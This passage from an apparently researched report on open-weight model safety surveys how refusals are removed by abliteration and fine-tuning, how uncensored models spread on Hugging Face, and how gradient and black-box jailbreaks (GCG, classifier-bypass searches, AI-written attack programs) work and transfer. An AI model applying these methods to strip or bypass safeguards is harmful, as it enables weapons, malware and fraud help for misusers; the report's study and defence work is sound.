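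Removing directions showed clearer differences between the categories. After Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals, models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the vague or impossible requests. Removing one direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories turned 70% to 87% of refusals into answers, depending on the model. For most single categories, removing that category's direction produced far fewer answers to the same requests.

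Refusal involves more than one direction inside a model, but treating it as a single direction is often good enough for removing refusals, provided the example requests are varied. The extra directions matter mainly for defence, because if a defender blocks the removal of one, an attacker can still try others.

### Side effects

Arditi and colleagues found that removing the refusal direction had a side effect, which was that scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. The test covers conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss. Wollschläger and colleagues reduced the loss by about 40% on average by using optimised directions, so part of it seems to come from imprecision in the original direction.

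Standard tests measure ability, so they can miss a change in judgement. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) looked for such a change in a task unrelated to refusal. The study compared Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B with an abliterated version of each. Each model read the same analysts' notes and debate about a company on the Warsaw Stock Exchange, then predicted whether its share price would rise or fall. Fafuła used 60 companies over 18 weeks and asked for each prediction five times, which produced 21,600 decisions across the four models. The two original models never refused in their 10,800 decisions, so there were no refusals for abliteration to remove.

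The abliterated models predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma (95% interval 8.5 to 16.0, from resampling the weeks) and 7.4 for Qwen (5.0 to 9.7). Fafuła had registered this hypothesis before collecting the data. Both altered models also used fewer words expressing uncertainty when asked to criticise their own decisions. Their stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.008 for Gemma and rose by 0.109 for Qwen. The optimism did not reflect insight, since no model beat holding the shares and the altered models' apparent advantage reversed in weeks when the market fell.

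The result on optimism is the firmest. A registered test of low confidence failed because almost no answers fell below the chosen threshold, and Fafuła settled the list of uncertainty words only after the run. Both altered models came from one publisher, so another way of removing refusals might have different effects. Fafuła discarded the first set of Gemma results because the altered download included an outdated template that garbled the instructions. A company that picks an "uncensored" model for ordinary work could get one whose judgement has shifted or whose files are faulty.

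### Whether newer models resist

Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA) is a newer method for removing refusals. Its developer reports that removing directions increasingly fails on recent models. ARA instead adjusts each chosen matrix by optimisation until the matrix's outputs on harmful requests resemble those on harmless ones.

Young tested the claim on five pairs of models, each an older and a newer release from the same family. Young put the same effort into searching for an edit to each model and set the same limit on how far the edit could shift the model's first token on harmless requests. Young then used an automatic classifier to count how many of 972 other harmful requests each edited model still refused. The table gives the newer model's refusal rate minus the older one's, in percentage points, so a positive number after removal means the newer model still refused more requests.

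| Older and newer model | Before any edit | After removing directions (average of methods) | After ARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral-Small-2409, Mistral-Small-3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

There is no general trend towards resistance. Resistance increased most clearly in OLMo, and only against methods that remove directions. Much of the apparent gain in the two Qwen pairs may arise because the newer models refused more to begin with. Chance also has a large effect on the results. When Young repeated the search on the smallest pair with a different random starting point, refusal rates moved by a median of 9.4 points, and the 14.2-point increase after ARA disappeared. Only the OLMo increase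 exceeded this variation by both of Young's estimates.

Testing only one removal method can be misleading. After the basic version of direction removal, Gemma-4-31B refused 90.1% of harmful requests, slightly more than before the edit, but after ARA it refused 0.6%. Direction removal is difficult on Gemma and OLMo partly because these models rescale each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, which lets some of the removed direction through. Correcting for this in one method lowered refusals in all four affected models, though it also cut Gemma-4-31B's average scores on ability tests by 21.4 points.

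Young's figures also understate what a determined person can achieve. Young's best edit left Olmo-3.1-32B refusing 10.8% of requests, but a version someone else had already published refused 0.7%, with average ability scores within a point of the original model's. The work takes little computing time. Young's searches on the larger models took a median of 18 minutes on a single data-centre chip for methods that remove directions and 81 minutes for ARA.

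### Defences aimed at abliteration

Ordinary refusals are short and similar, which may be why one direction captures so much of them. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, trained three small models to give longer refusals, with a neutral overview of the topic, then the refusal, then the ethical reasons for it. After abliteration, these models still refused 91% to 97% of harmful requests, compared with 14% to 21% for ordinary versions. The training itself lowered MMLU scores by up to 1.3 points. The paper tested the standard attack, which removes a single direction calculated from averages, so the result gives little indication of how the models would fare against ARA or the removal of several directions.

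Abliteration-Resistant Tuning (ART), which Kuo and colleagues introduced in May 2026, runs the attack during training. At each step, ART computes a refusal direction for every layer and tries removing each one. It picks the layer where removal makes harmful answers most likely, then adjusts the model's weights to make those answers less likely even after the removal. It also trains the model on normal refusals so that the model still refuses when no direction has been removed.

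ART cut the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49% on Gemma 3 1B and from 99% to 65% on Llama 3.1 8B. These rates are high partly because Kuo and colleagues counted a request as answered if at least one of many altered versions of the model (up to 96 for Llama) answered it. This is a fair test for open weights because an attacker can make as many versions as they like. ART also made the Gemma model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none. It did not reduce the success rate of fine-tuning, which was 76.6% on the ordinary Llama model and 76.8% on the protected one. Combining ART with a defence designed against fine-tuning lowered that rate to 43%, but abliteration still succeeded 67% of the time.

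Another defense plants a decoy signal for the attacker to remove, which leaves the real refusal direction in place. Young cites a result in which this cut an attack's success rate on Llama 3 8B from 88.7% to 18%. *Fool's Gold* (2026) reports that attackers who estimated the direction again raised the success rate to 65%.

*INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier defences share this weakness. They make refusals survive the loss of one estimated direction, but harmful and harmless requests still produce clearly different activations, so an attacker can find another direction using different requests or a different layer. INSEP trains the model to make the two groups overlap. It measures their separation along the refusal direction as the squared distance between the two averages, divided by the sum of the two variances. If the averages are 4 apart and each group has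 a variance of 1, the separation is 16/2 = 8. If the averages are only 1 apart, it falls to 0.5, and the difference between them is much less useful to an attacker. Other training terms preserve the model's original refusals and its normal answers, since making the groups overlap could otherwise destroy both.

Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defences, including ART, under five attacks on eight models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. INSEP had the best average score on a measure that combined safety and answer quality. If quality weren't counted, a model that produces nonsense would pass as safe. The researchers did not test fine-tuning, which they treat as a separate threat, so an attacker who can't abliterate an INSEP model might still succeed by retraining it.

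All these defences try to preserve the model's refusals, but they leave the dangerous knowledge in the weights. *Fool's Gold* instead assumes that the attacker will remove the refusals, and changes what the model produces afterwards. Young describes the resulting model as giving falsified answers to most hazardous requests once its refusals are gone. How much this protects would depend on whether the attacker can tell false answers from true ones.

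## How models without refusals spread, and what hosting sites do about them

Once one person removes a model's refusals and publishes the altered weights, anyone can download the result and get answers to harmful requests without knowing how the edit works. People have shared such models since at least 2023. That year, according to the forum post *what does abliteration actually cost*, Eric Hartford released an "uncensored" version of the model Wizard-Vicuna, fine-tuned on data with the refusals removed. Abliteration, another way to remove refusals, followed in 2024.

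### Counting the altered models

The most detailed survey is *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025). Sokhansanj used a program to search the names, tags and descriptions of models on Hugging Face for terms such as "uncensored", "abliterat" and "unsafe". Removing image generators and other systems that don't produce text left 8,608 repositories (pages that usually hold one model each) as of 9 September 2025, when the site had more than 2 million models.

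The figure is approximate. The search terms included "roleplay", which also describes models built for interactive fiction, and the search would miss altered models whose makers didn't advertise the change. Some repositories also hold converted copies of a model that someone else altered, so there are fewer distinct altered models than repositories.

Although 1,303 accounts had uploaded these models, the top five accounted for 60.6% of downloads and the top twenty for 85.8%. The busiest account hosted 1,593 repositories and accounted for 21.5% of downloads. Most seem to be individuals or small teams, some of whom convert other people's models into convenient formats on a large scale. The most common model size was about 8 billion parameters, small enough for a mid-range graphics card, and more than half of the repositories included a file format designed for ordinary computers.

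Sokhansanj gave 20 of the altered models and five unaltered ones 50 unsafe requests on subjects such as fraud, disinformation and criminal instructions. GPT-5 classified the responses, and on a sample of 300 it agreed with Sokhansanj 99.7% of the time about whether the model had complied. The altered models complied at least partly with 80.0% of requests on average, and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. One unaltered model complied with 39%, so the other four averaged about 14%. Among the altered models, compliance did not consistently rise or fall with size.

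Compliance increased most for plainly harmful instructions, such as requests for phishing scripts, rising from almost nothing to more than 75%. It increased least for requests for biased content, perhaps because people who alter models care less about removing those refusals. The test measured whether a model answered, so a confident but wrong answer could count as compliance. Because Sokhansanj picked models that appeared to have been altered, the results don't show how many of the 8,608 had lost their refusals.

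Later counts used different search terms, so they can't be compared with Sokhansanj's to show a trend. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July 2026. The last tag refers to Heretic, a program that automates abliteration. The total is lower than Sokhansanj's from ten months earlier, but this count covers far fewer terms.

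Counts of models labelled "abliterated" are better evidence of growth. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026, put the number of these models on Hugging Face at over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024. It cited NCITE, a US counterterrorism research centre, which found that abliterated models now outnumber those altered in other ways. They are still only about 0.2% of the site's models, based on the total of more than 3 million given in Huang (2026), *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*.

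### What downloads show about use

Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads of the surveyed models but had no figures for about a tenth of the repositories. A single popular small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had slightly fewer downloads, at 38.4 million. Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the Financial Times that people had used the tool to make more than 3,500 altered models since its release in 2025, and that these had been downloaded 13 million times. Weidmann has an interest in the tool looking popular, and some of those downloads may also be included in Sokhansanj's total.

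Hugging Face counts downloads, so someone who runs a model on rented computers may be counted again each time they download it to a new one, but the count leaves out copies that users pass to each other. The totals show that altered models are easy to find and that many people or programs download them, but not how many people use them or what for.

The evidence of harmful use is mostly anecdotal. Michigan Public describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, one user wanted to use AI to make scam calls, and another recommended Heretic. Several people on X said they used abliterated models to make pornography. These users' claims and recommendations are weaker evidence than a criminal case would be.

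Samuel Hunter, NCITE's director of academic research, worries less about the information than about how the models deliver it. Some abliterated models respond to a plan for violence with cheerful encouragement. Hunter fears this could push an isolated person further toward violence, a risk that counting refusals doesn't measure.

### How removal became routine

Noam Schwartz, who heads the AI security company Alice, says that removing a model's safeguards used to take a senior data scientist, but that anyone with a $400 laptop can now do it. *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026) describes how Alice altered six models with Heretic, a tool that takes two typed commands, and gave each 110 requests about weapons, malware, phishing, child exploitation and extremism. The original models consistently refused, while the altered versions answered 96% to 100% of the requests.

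This is well above Sokhansanj's 80%, but the two tests used different models as well as different requests. Alice made all its altered models with one current tool, while Sokhansanj tested models that other people had made by various methods and uploaded. Orr also concludes that stronger safety training in the original models gave no protection. Six models are too few to establish that, and Young's comparison of older and newer models found that resistance varied with both the model and the removal method. Alice sells AI safety services, so it benefits from concern about the problem.

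In May 2026 the Financial Times published tests it ran with Alice. According to the Irish Times' reprint, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the Financial Times used Heretic to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered a question about the lethal dose of a poison, a topic the original had refused to discuss. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about releasing a toxic gas indoors, wrote code for stealing credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse.

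Weidmann told the newspaper that the safeguards on Google's Gemma 4 had been removed 90 minutes after its release. Google replied that abliteration is "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and that it tests its models before release. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said it holds back models it considers a catastrophic risk unless it can reduce the risk enough.

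### Altered models as a paid service

OpenRouter is a service that gives access to models from many companies. When Sokhansanj checked it in October 2025, only one of its 529 models was uncensored. Almost anyone who wanted an uncensored model therefore had to run it themselves, which limited most people to small models.

A start-up in Palo Alto, California, has begun selling access to large models without refusals. It is called Abliteration, after the technique used to remove them. At the end of August it launched an altered version of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released that month (Wright, 2026, *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*). In October it added a cheaper service based on a DeepSeek model (Wright, 2026, *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’*). The company presents both as tools for security work that other models refuse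 to do.

Customers of such a service don't need hardware or technical skill. With GLM-5.3, they may be buying convenience more than a new ability to misuse the model, because its original refusals were already weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic analysis, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past those refusals in 64% to 100% of simulated tests.

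Like any host, the company can decide which requests its models answer, and a spokesperson told Wright that they won't write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. But the company advertises that it doesn't keep customers' requests or the models' answers, which makes it hard to spot misuse spread over several sessions. TechCrunch, cited by Wright, found that the service would write code to steal passwords saved in the Chrome browser and would help users grow a dangerous pathogen.

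A government could regulate a company with a US address far more easily than a file that people have already copied. But in September 2026, no US federal policy required developers to build particular safeguards into their models, according to Wright, and the government's voluntary pre-release checks exempted open-source models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, called it "alarming" that American companies could sell dangerous capabilities without regulation.

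### The case for models that do not refuse

Weidmann calls refusals "censorship" and compares a language model to a search engine, a tool that criminals use along with everyone else. Weidmann believes that a few large companies decide what everybody may ask, and that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, their advantage will become permanent. This divide already exists to some extent, since a hobbyist or a small firm may never qualify for the vetted access that Anthropic and OpenAI offer.

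Security work provides the clearest practical case. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) recounts how Hugging Face investigated a break-in by AI agents in July. Staff first tried leading commercial models through their APIs, but this didn't work for an investigation that involved submitting large amounts of real attack data. They instead used a copy of the ordinary version of GLM-5.2, with its refusals intact. The episode is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model they can run themselves, but weaker evidence that they need one without refusals.

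Even some critics see uses for altered models. Schwartz says they can help catch criminals and support cybersecurity research, and Hunter suggests police could use them to simulate terrorist plots. Weidmann says most demand comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of Stokel-Walker's article. Nobody can check that claim, because the models run privately. Catherine Flick, a professor who studies technology ethics, told Stokel-Walker that the possible benefits don't outweigh the risks, and that whoever releases such a model loses control of it.

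Arditi, whose research led to abliteration, told Stokel-Walker of feeling "a bit torn". According to 何, Arditi wants a middle way between models that the developer fully controls and models with almost every restriction removed. Researchers would look for ways to let people customise a model without removing all its safeguards. A security firm might then get a model that analyses malware but still refuses to help with nerve agents. If the weights were open, though, a user could still remove the remaining refusals.

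### What Hugging Face removes and what it leaves

Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker points out that an abliterated model does not necessarily break this rule, since someone can remove a model's refusals without intending it for attacks. The site has to judge what a model is for, often with only the uploader's description as evidence.

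In early October 2026 the site took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it as "abliterated for offensive cyber". The same uploader's other altered models stayed up, including another abliterated GLM-5.3 that refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests in the uploader's own tests. Users must accept conditions before downloading it. If only the name broke the rule, an uploader could comply by renaming the file, and the model would be just as useful to an attacker.

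Hugging Face has not applied even that standard consistently. In November Stokel-Walker found several models from other uploaders that were openly marketed for offensive hacking. The makers of one, also based on GLM-5.3, said it had produced ransomware and keyloggers (programs that secretly record what someone types) in their tests. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed one such model and left others.

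GitHub, which hosts Heretic's code, has a similar policy. It told the Financial Times that it bans content that directly supports attacks under way, but allows code that could be used to develop malware, because such code has educational value and helps security researchers. A program that removes refusals is less directly connected to any particular attack than malware is, so this policy is unlikely to cover it.

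Nvidia could soon be responsible for Hugging Face's choices. On 3 September Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised that the site would keep supporting open-weight models "from every model builder". Nvidia sells chips, so it has a commercial reason to keep the site's catalogue broad. But it is also much larger than Hugging Face and has more to lose if an attacker turns out to have used a model from the site.

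Stricter enforcement could considerably reduce casual use. Hugging Face is by far the main source of altered models, and five accounts supplied about 60% of the downloads in Sokhansanj's survey, so the site could disrupt much of the supply by acting against a few uploaders. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but sees a difference between that and offering the finished models to everyone.

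Conditions on downloads would do less, because other users can upload a copy without those conditions. Sokhansanj notes that third-party copies on Hugging Face often don't require a login even when the original developer does. Takedowns would also leave other existing copies in place, and people could upload those to smaller sites. Weidmann is already working to keep Heretic available if platforms start removing abliterated models, according to Michigan Public. Anyone with Heretic and an unaltered model can make a new abliterated copy in minutes.

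## What access to the weights adds to jailbreak attacks

A jailbreak changes only a model's input, so it can work on models that the attacker cannot alter, such as a hospital's chatbot or Claude. Having one model's weights can make it easier to find jailbreaks, even for other models. Open weights could therefore weaken the safeguards of models whose weights stay private.

### White-box and black-box access

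*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) classifies attackers by what they can observe. An attacker with white-box access can read the model's weights and activations and compute gradients, which measure how the model's output responds to small changes. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access and can test attacks on it unmonitored. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read the outputs. Some services return the probabilities of possible next tokens along with the text, which gives the attacker much more information.

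### How gradients guide the search

Before 2023, people found most jailbreaks by hand. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a program that automates the search. GCG adds a string of 20 tokens, usually gibberish, to a harmful request and keeps changing the string to make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. A model that begins by agreeing tends to continue with the harmful answer.

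The program tries to minimise a number called the loss:

L(x) = −log p(y | x)

Here *x* is the request with the string added, *y* is an opening that agrees to the request, and p(y | x) is the probability that the model produces that opening. Raising the probability from 1% to 50% lowers the loss from 4.6 to 0.7.

The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number in the input. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would change if that number changed slightly. Tokens can't change slightly, so GCG represents each position in the string as a list with one entry per token in the vocabulary, set to 1 for the current token and 0 for the others. The slope at each entry estimates how the loss would change if that token took the position.

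Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a 20-token string allows 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 single-token changes. An attacker with the weights can rank them all with one gradient calculation, which takes about as much computation as a few ordinary runs of the model. The ranking is approximate because a gradient describes the effect of a small change, and swapping a token is a large one. The GCG attack therefore tests 512 of the more promising changes by running the model, and keeps the best. Over 500 rounds this takes 256,000 runs, whereas testing every possible change would take 640,000 runs for a single round. Someone attacking a hosted model can't compute the ranking, and has to send each candidate as a request that the operator can log and count.

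Zou and colleagues used 25 harmful requests to build one string for each of two open-weight models, then tested each string on 100 other requests. The string for Vicuna 7B worked on 98% of them, and the string for Llama 2 7B worked on 84%. The best earlier program did equally well on Vicuna but worked on 35% of the requests for Llama 2.

Gradients may contribute less than they appear to to the success of GCG, which uses them to rank possible token changes. In *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026) replaced this ranking with random token changes. With about 250,000 test runs each, the random search succeeded on 42% of requests to Llama 2 7B and GCG on 45%, a difference within the margin of error. Other improvements, none of which used gradients, raised the random search's success rate to 80%. The search still needed token probabilities to judge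 whether a change had helped, but an attacker with a private copy of the model can get those without limit. The comparison covers one old model, but it suggests that unlimited private testing helps an attacker more than gradients do.

Long searches can also defeat the safeguards on hosted models. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) got past Anthropic's classifiers for $330 and OpenAI's for $210, learning only whether each request had been flagged. The searches took 660,000 and 800,000 queries respectively and triggered many flags. The researchers used accounts exempt from bans, and an ordinary account would probably have been banned before the search finished.

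### Whether jailbreaks transfer to hosted models

A jailbreak transfers if it works on a model other than the one the attacker developed it on. Zou and colleagues developed strings on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open-weight models, and sent them to hosted models. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tested GCG strings on some newer ones. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered.

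| Hosted model | Test | Plain request | With GCG strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Zou and colleagues | 1.8 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | Zou and colleagues | 8.0 | 46.9 |
| PaLM 2 | Zou and colleagues | 0.0 | 66.0 |
| Claude 1 | Zou and colleagues | 0.0 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | Zou and colleagues | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | Luo and Han | 56 | 99 |
| GPT-4o | Luo and Han | 7 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Luo and Han | 5 | 2 |

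Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of several strings worked. Luo and Han allowed 15 attempts per request, whether or not they added a string, which may partly explain why GPT-3.5 answered so many requests that had no string in their test.

GCG strings transferred well to most hosted models in 2023, but on Claude Sonnet 4 they did no better than asking plainly. Other methods still transfer to some newer models. One that Luo and Han tested had a 44% success rate on Claude Sonnet 4 but 9% on GPT-4o. Nurlanov and colleagues searched for jailbreaks using several open-weight models at once, and their success rates were 82.9% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 51.2% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 22.0% on GPT-4 Turbo. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025 and the other models named here from 2023 and 2024, so these results may not hold for the hosted models of late 2026.

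How well a jailbreak transfers between two models seems to depend on how similarly they represent text. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) compared 20 open-weight models by checking whether the same harmless prompts were close together in each model's activations. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer. This fits Zou and colleagues' suspicion that their strings worked well on GPT models because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers.

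In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 strings for each of four open-weight models. The strings that transferred to other models were mainly those that pushed activations strongly away from the refusal direction. Strings from Llama 3.2 1B also worked better on the less resistant Qwen 2.5 3B than Qwen's strings worked on Llama.

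Strings often fail to transfer to other models because the search fits them too closely to one model. Nurlanov and colleagues found that strings of 40 to 60 tokens worked best on the original model, while strings of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better. Zou and colleagues saw transfer rise and then fall as their search went on. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) found inconsistent transfer even among 13 open-weight models.

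Jailbreaks developed on an open-weight model may transfer better if the attacker first trains that model to imitate the target. Angell and colleagues trained three open-weight models on other models' answers to 52,000 harmless requests. Jailbreaks developed on the retrained models then worked better on the models that had supplied the answers. Because the requests were harmless, a filter for harmful content would not have stopped an attacker from collecting those answers. All the targets were open-weight models standing in for hosted ones. If the result also holds for hosted models, Anthropic's classifiers against distillation may also make Claude harder to jailbreak.

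One developer's release can therefore weaken another's safeguards, but there is little evidence that the effect on recent hosted models is large. Attackers also have good alternatives that don't need weights. In Luo and Han's test, the most effective attack disguised requests using a fixed template. It succeeded on 98% of requests to GPT-4o and 60% to Claude Sonnet 4, given 36 attempts at each request. A hosted model may also have classifiers that a transferred jailbreak must get past. Angell and colleagues recommend such external safeguards because they doubt that refusals trained into the weights can withstand transferred jailbreaks.

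### Whether gradient attacks are the main danger

Someone who has a model's weights and wants harmful answers from it seldom needs a gradient-based jailbreak, because removing the refusals by abliteration or fine-tuning is usually easier.

Simpler jailbreaks often beat gradient searches. *Sockpuppetting* (Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, 2026) tested one that requires control over how software formats the conversation, which anyone running their own copy of a model has. The attack took almost no computation and succeeded on 22% of requests to Gemma 7B, 90% to Llama 3.1 8B and 99% to Qwen3 8B. Its success rate was up to 82 percentage points higher than that of GCG, a gradient search, in the same tests.

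Black-box attacks also succeeded more often than the gradient-based GCG in tests on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GCG succeeded on only 4.0% of harmful requests. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), another language model repeatedly rephrased each request, without using gradients, and succeeded on 15 of 38. Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, reached 39.7% by spreading the attack over several messages, compared with 6.4% for single messages. The three tests used different requests and different judges of success, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Chang and colleagues work for Cisco, which sells AI security products, but the other evidence agrees with their finding that black-box conversations worked on all eight open-weight models they tested.

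GCG also succeeded less often on gpt-oss-20b than on two much smaller models, Qwen2.5 0.5B (62.6% of requests) and Llama 3.2 1B (39.9%). *The Resurgence of GCG* attributes the decline to model size. But the three models come from different developers, so differences in safety training could explain it equally well.

Gradient attacks are more dangerous for people who deploy open-weight models for others, because outsiders can search for jailbreaks on their own copies of the model. These deployers may also face prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. The victim is the agent's user, and the outsider cannot change the agent's weights.

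Searches against such targets are improving. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote, tested and revised new attack programs with little human help. Their best program made Meta-SecAlign-70B, an open-weight model trained to resist prompt injection, obey the injected instruction in all 50 test cases. The best earlier program succeeded in 82%. The attack only had to make the model output a particular word, which is easier than making an agent leak files.

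The agents also attacked OpenAI's guard model gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Their best program got 80% of 40 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons past the guard, compared with 47.5% for the best existing program.

Fine-tuning a model may stop ready-made jailbreak strings from working on it. In *Snare* (2026), a paper on defending against these attacks, strings developed on three original models never worked on versions fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. A deployer who fine-tunes a model and keeps the new weights private might therefore gain some protection, though training for an ordinary business task may not change the model in the same way. If the deployer publishes the new weights, attackers can use them to search for new strings.

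### What defenders gain from the same access

Defenders can use white-box access to test a safeguard's worst-case performance. Nasr and colleagues examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most with reported attack success rates near zero. The original tests had used fixed lists of known attacks or general-purpose searches with small computing budgets. When they adapted their attacks to each defence and used more computing power, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Attacks on Meta's SecAlign model in simulated office tasks, for example, succeeded 96% of the time, up from 2% in a test with fixed attacks.

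Gradients were only one of the methods, and Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks "still unreliable". They generally prefer to search over text directly, using language models that propose changes or reinforcement learning, which trains an attacking model on its own successes. Against one defence that adds protective text to the prompt, reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time and gradient attacks 96%. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while human testers collectively succeeded in all of them. Surviving an automated test is therefore weak evidence that a defence works, even if the test used full access to the model.

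Access to the weights also lets developers use adversarial training, in which they train a model to respond safely to attacks. Nasr and colleagues found that training on a fixed collection of attacks gave little protection. Circuit Breakers, a jailbreak defence of this type, failed in every case once attackers adapted to it. Based on earlier work with image classifiers, Nasr and colleagues argue that developers have to generate new attacks against the model as it changes during training, and that even then the training protects mainly against the kinds of attack it includes. ART, a defence against abliteration, applies the same principle.

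With the weights, researchers can also study why an attack works. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, traced the flow of information inside models and found that the most widely effective GCG strings dominate what the model attends to just before it answers. Suppressing this effect at least halved the attacks' success, with little harm to ordinary answers. They also used this finding to make some strings up to five times as widely effective, so publishing it helps attackers too.

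Developers of hosted models already have white-box access to their own systems, and open weights give universities, small companies and independent testers that kind of access too. *Claudini* proposes that every new defence should at least withstand attack programs written by AI agents, and these groups could run that test themselves. One of the two best agents in that study, Kimi K2.6, also has public weights.

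Adversarial training helps careful deployers most, because a misuser with a private copy can undo it by fine-tuning. It would have some value against misusers if a developer found a way to make refusals hard to remove, because jailbreaks would then be an obvious way to get around the refusals.

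## Safety lost by accident through fine-tuning, quantization and merging

A company that adapts an open-weight model for its own use can accidentally weaken the model's refusals. Three common changes carry this risk: fine-tuning on the company's own examples, quantization (storing the weights with fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware), and merging (combining the weights of several models without further training). The evidence is strongest for fine-tuning. Quantization and merging weaken refusals in some models, do not affect them in others, and occasionally make a model refuse more.

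### Fine-tuning on harmful and harmless examples

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that even harmless training data can weaken refusals. They fine-tuned the open-weight Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune through its API. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use that the companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated the answers for harm from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage rated 5.

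| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8 → 88.8 | 0.3 → 50.0 |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8 → 91.8 | 0.3 → 80.0 |
| 10 examples of obedience | 0 → 87.3 | 0 → 68.2 |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5 → 31.8 | 0.3 → 16.1 |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5 → 23.9 | 0.6 → 12.1 |

The starting rates differ because the tests used different system prompts. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. The obedience examples contained nothing harmful. They taught the model to call itself an "absolutely obedient agent" and to begin its answers by agreeing. Qi and colleagues checked these examples with moderation tools, and none of the tools flagged them.

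Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers, similar to data a company might use to train an assistant. One training pass on either made both models noticeably less safe, though the deliberate attacks did far more damage. Larger learning rates and smaller batches, which make training less stable, generally made the loss of safety worse. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst-affected subjects, so a company that tested only a few other subjects could miss the problem.

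### Which harmless data does most damage

Some harmless datasets are much riskier than others. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters. They counted refusals as weakened if the share of harmful requests a model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points.

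Most of these versions used LoRA instead of retraining all the weights. Across seven of the models, training on 1,600 Alpaca examples weakened refusals in all 21 runs. Dolly weakened them in 18 of 21 runs, and a set of programming instructions in 15. School maths problems and medical exam questions mostly left refusals intact. Llama 3.1 8B, which normally refuses to explain how to rob a bank, produced a numbered plan after training on Alpaca but still refused after training on the maths problems.

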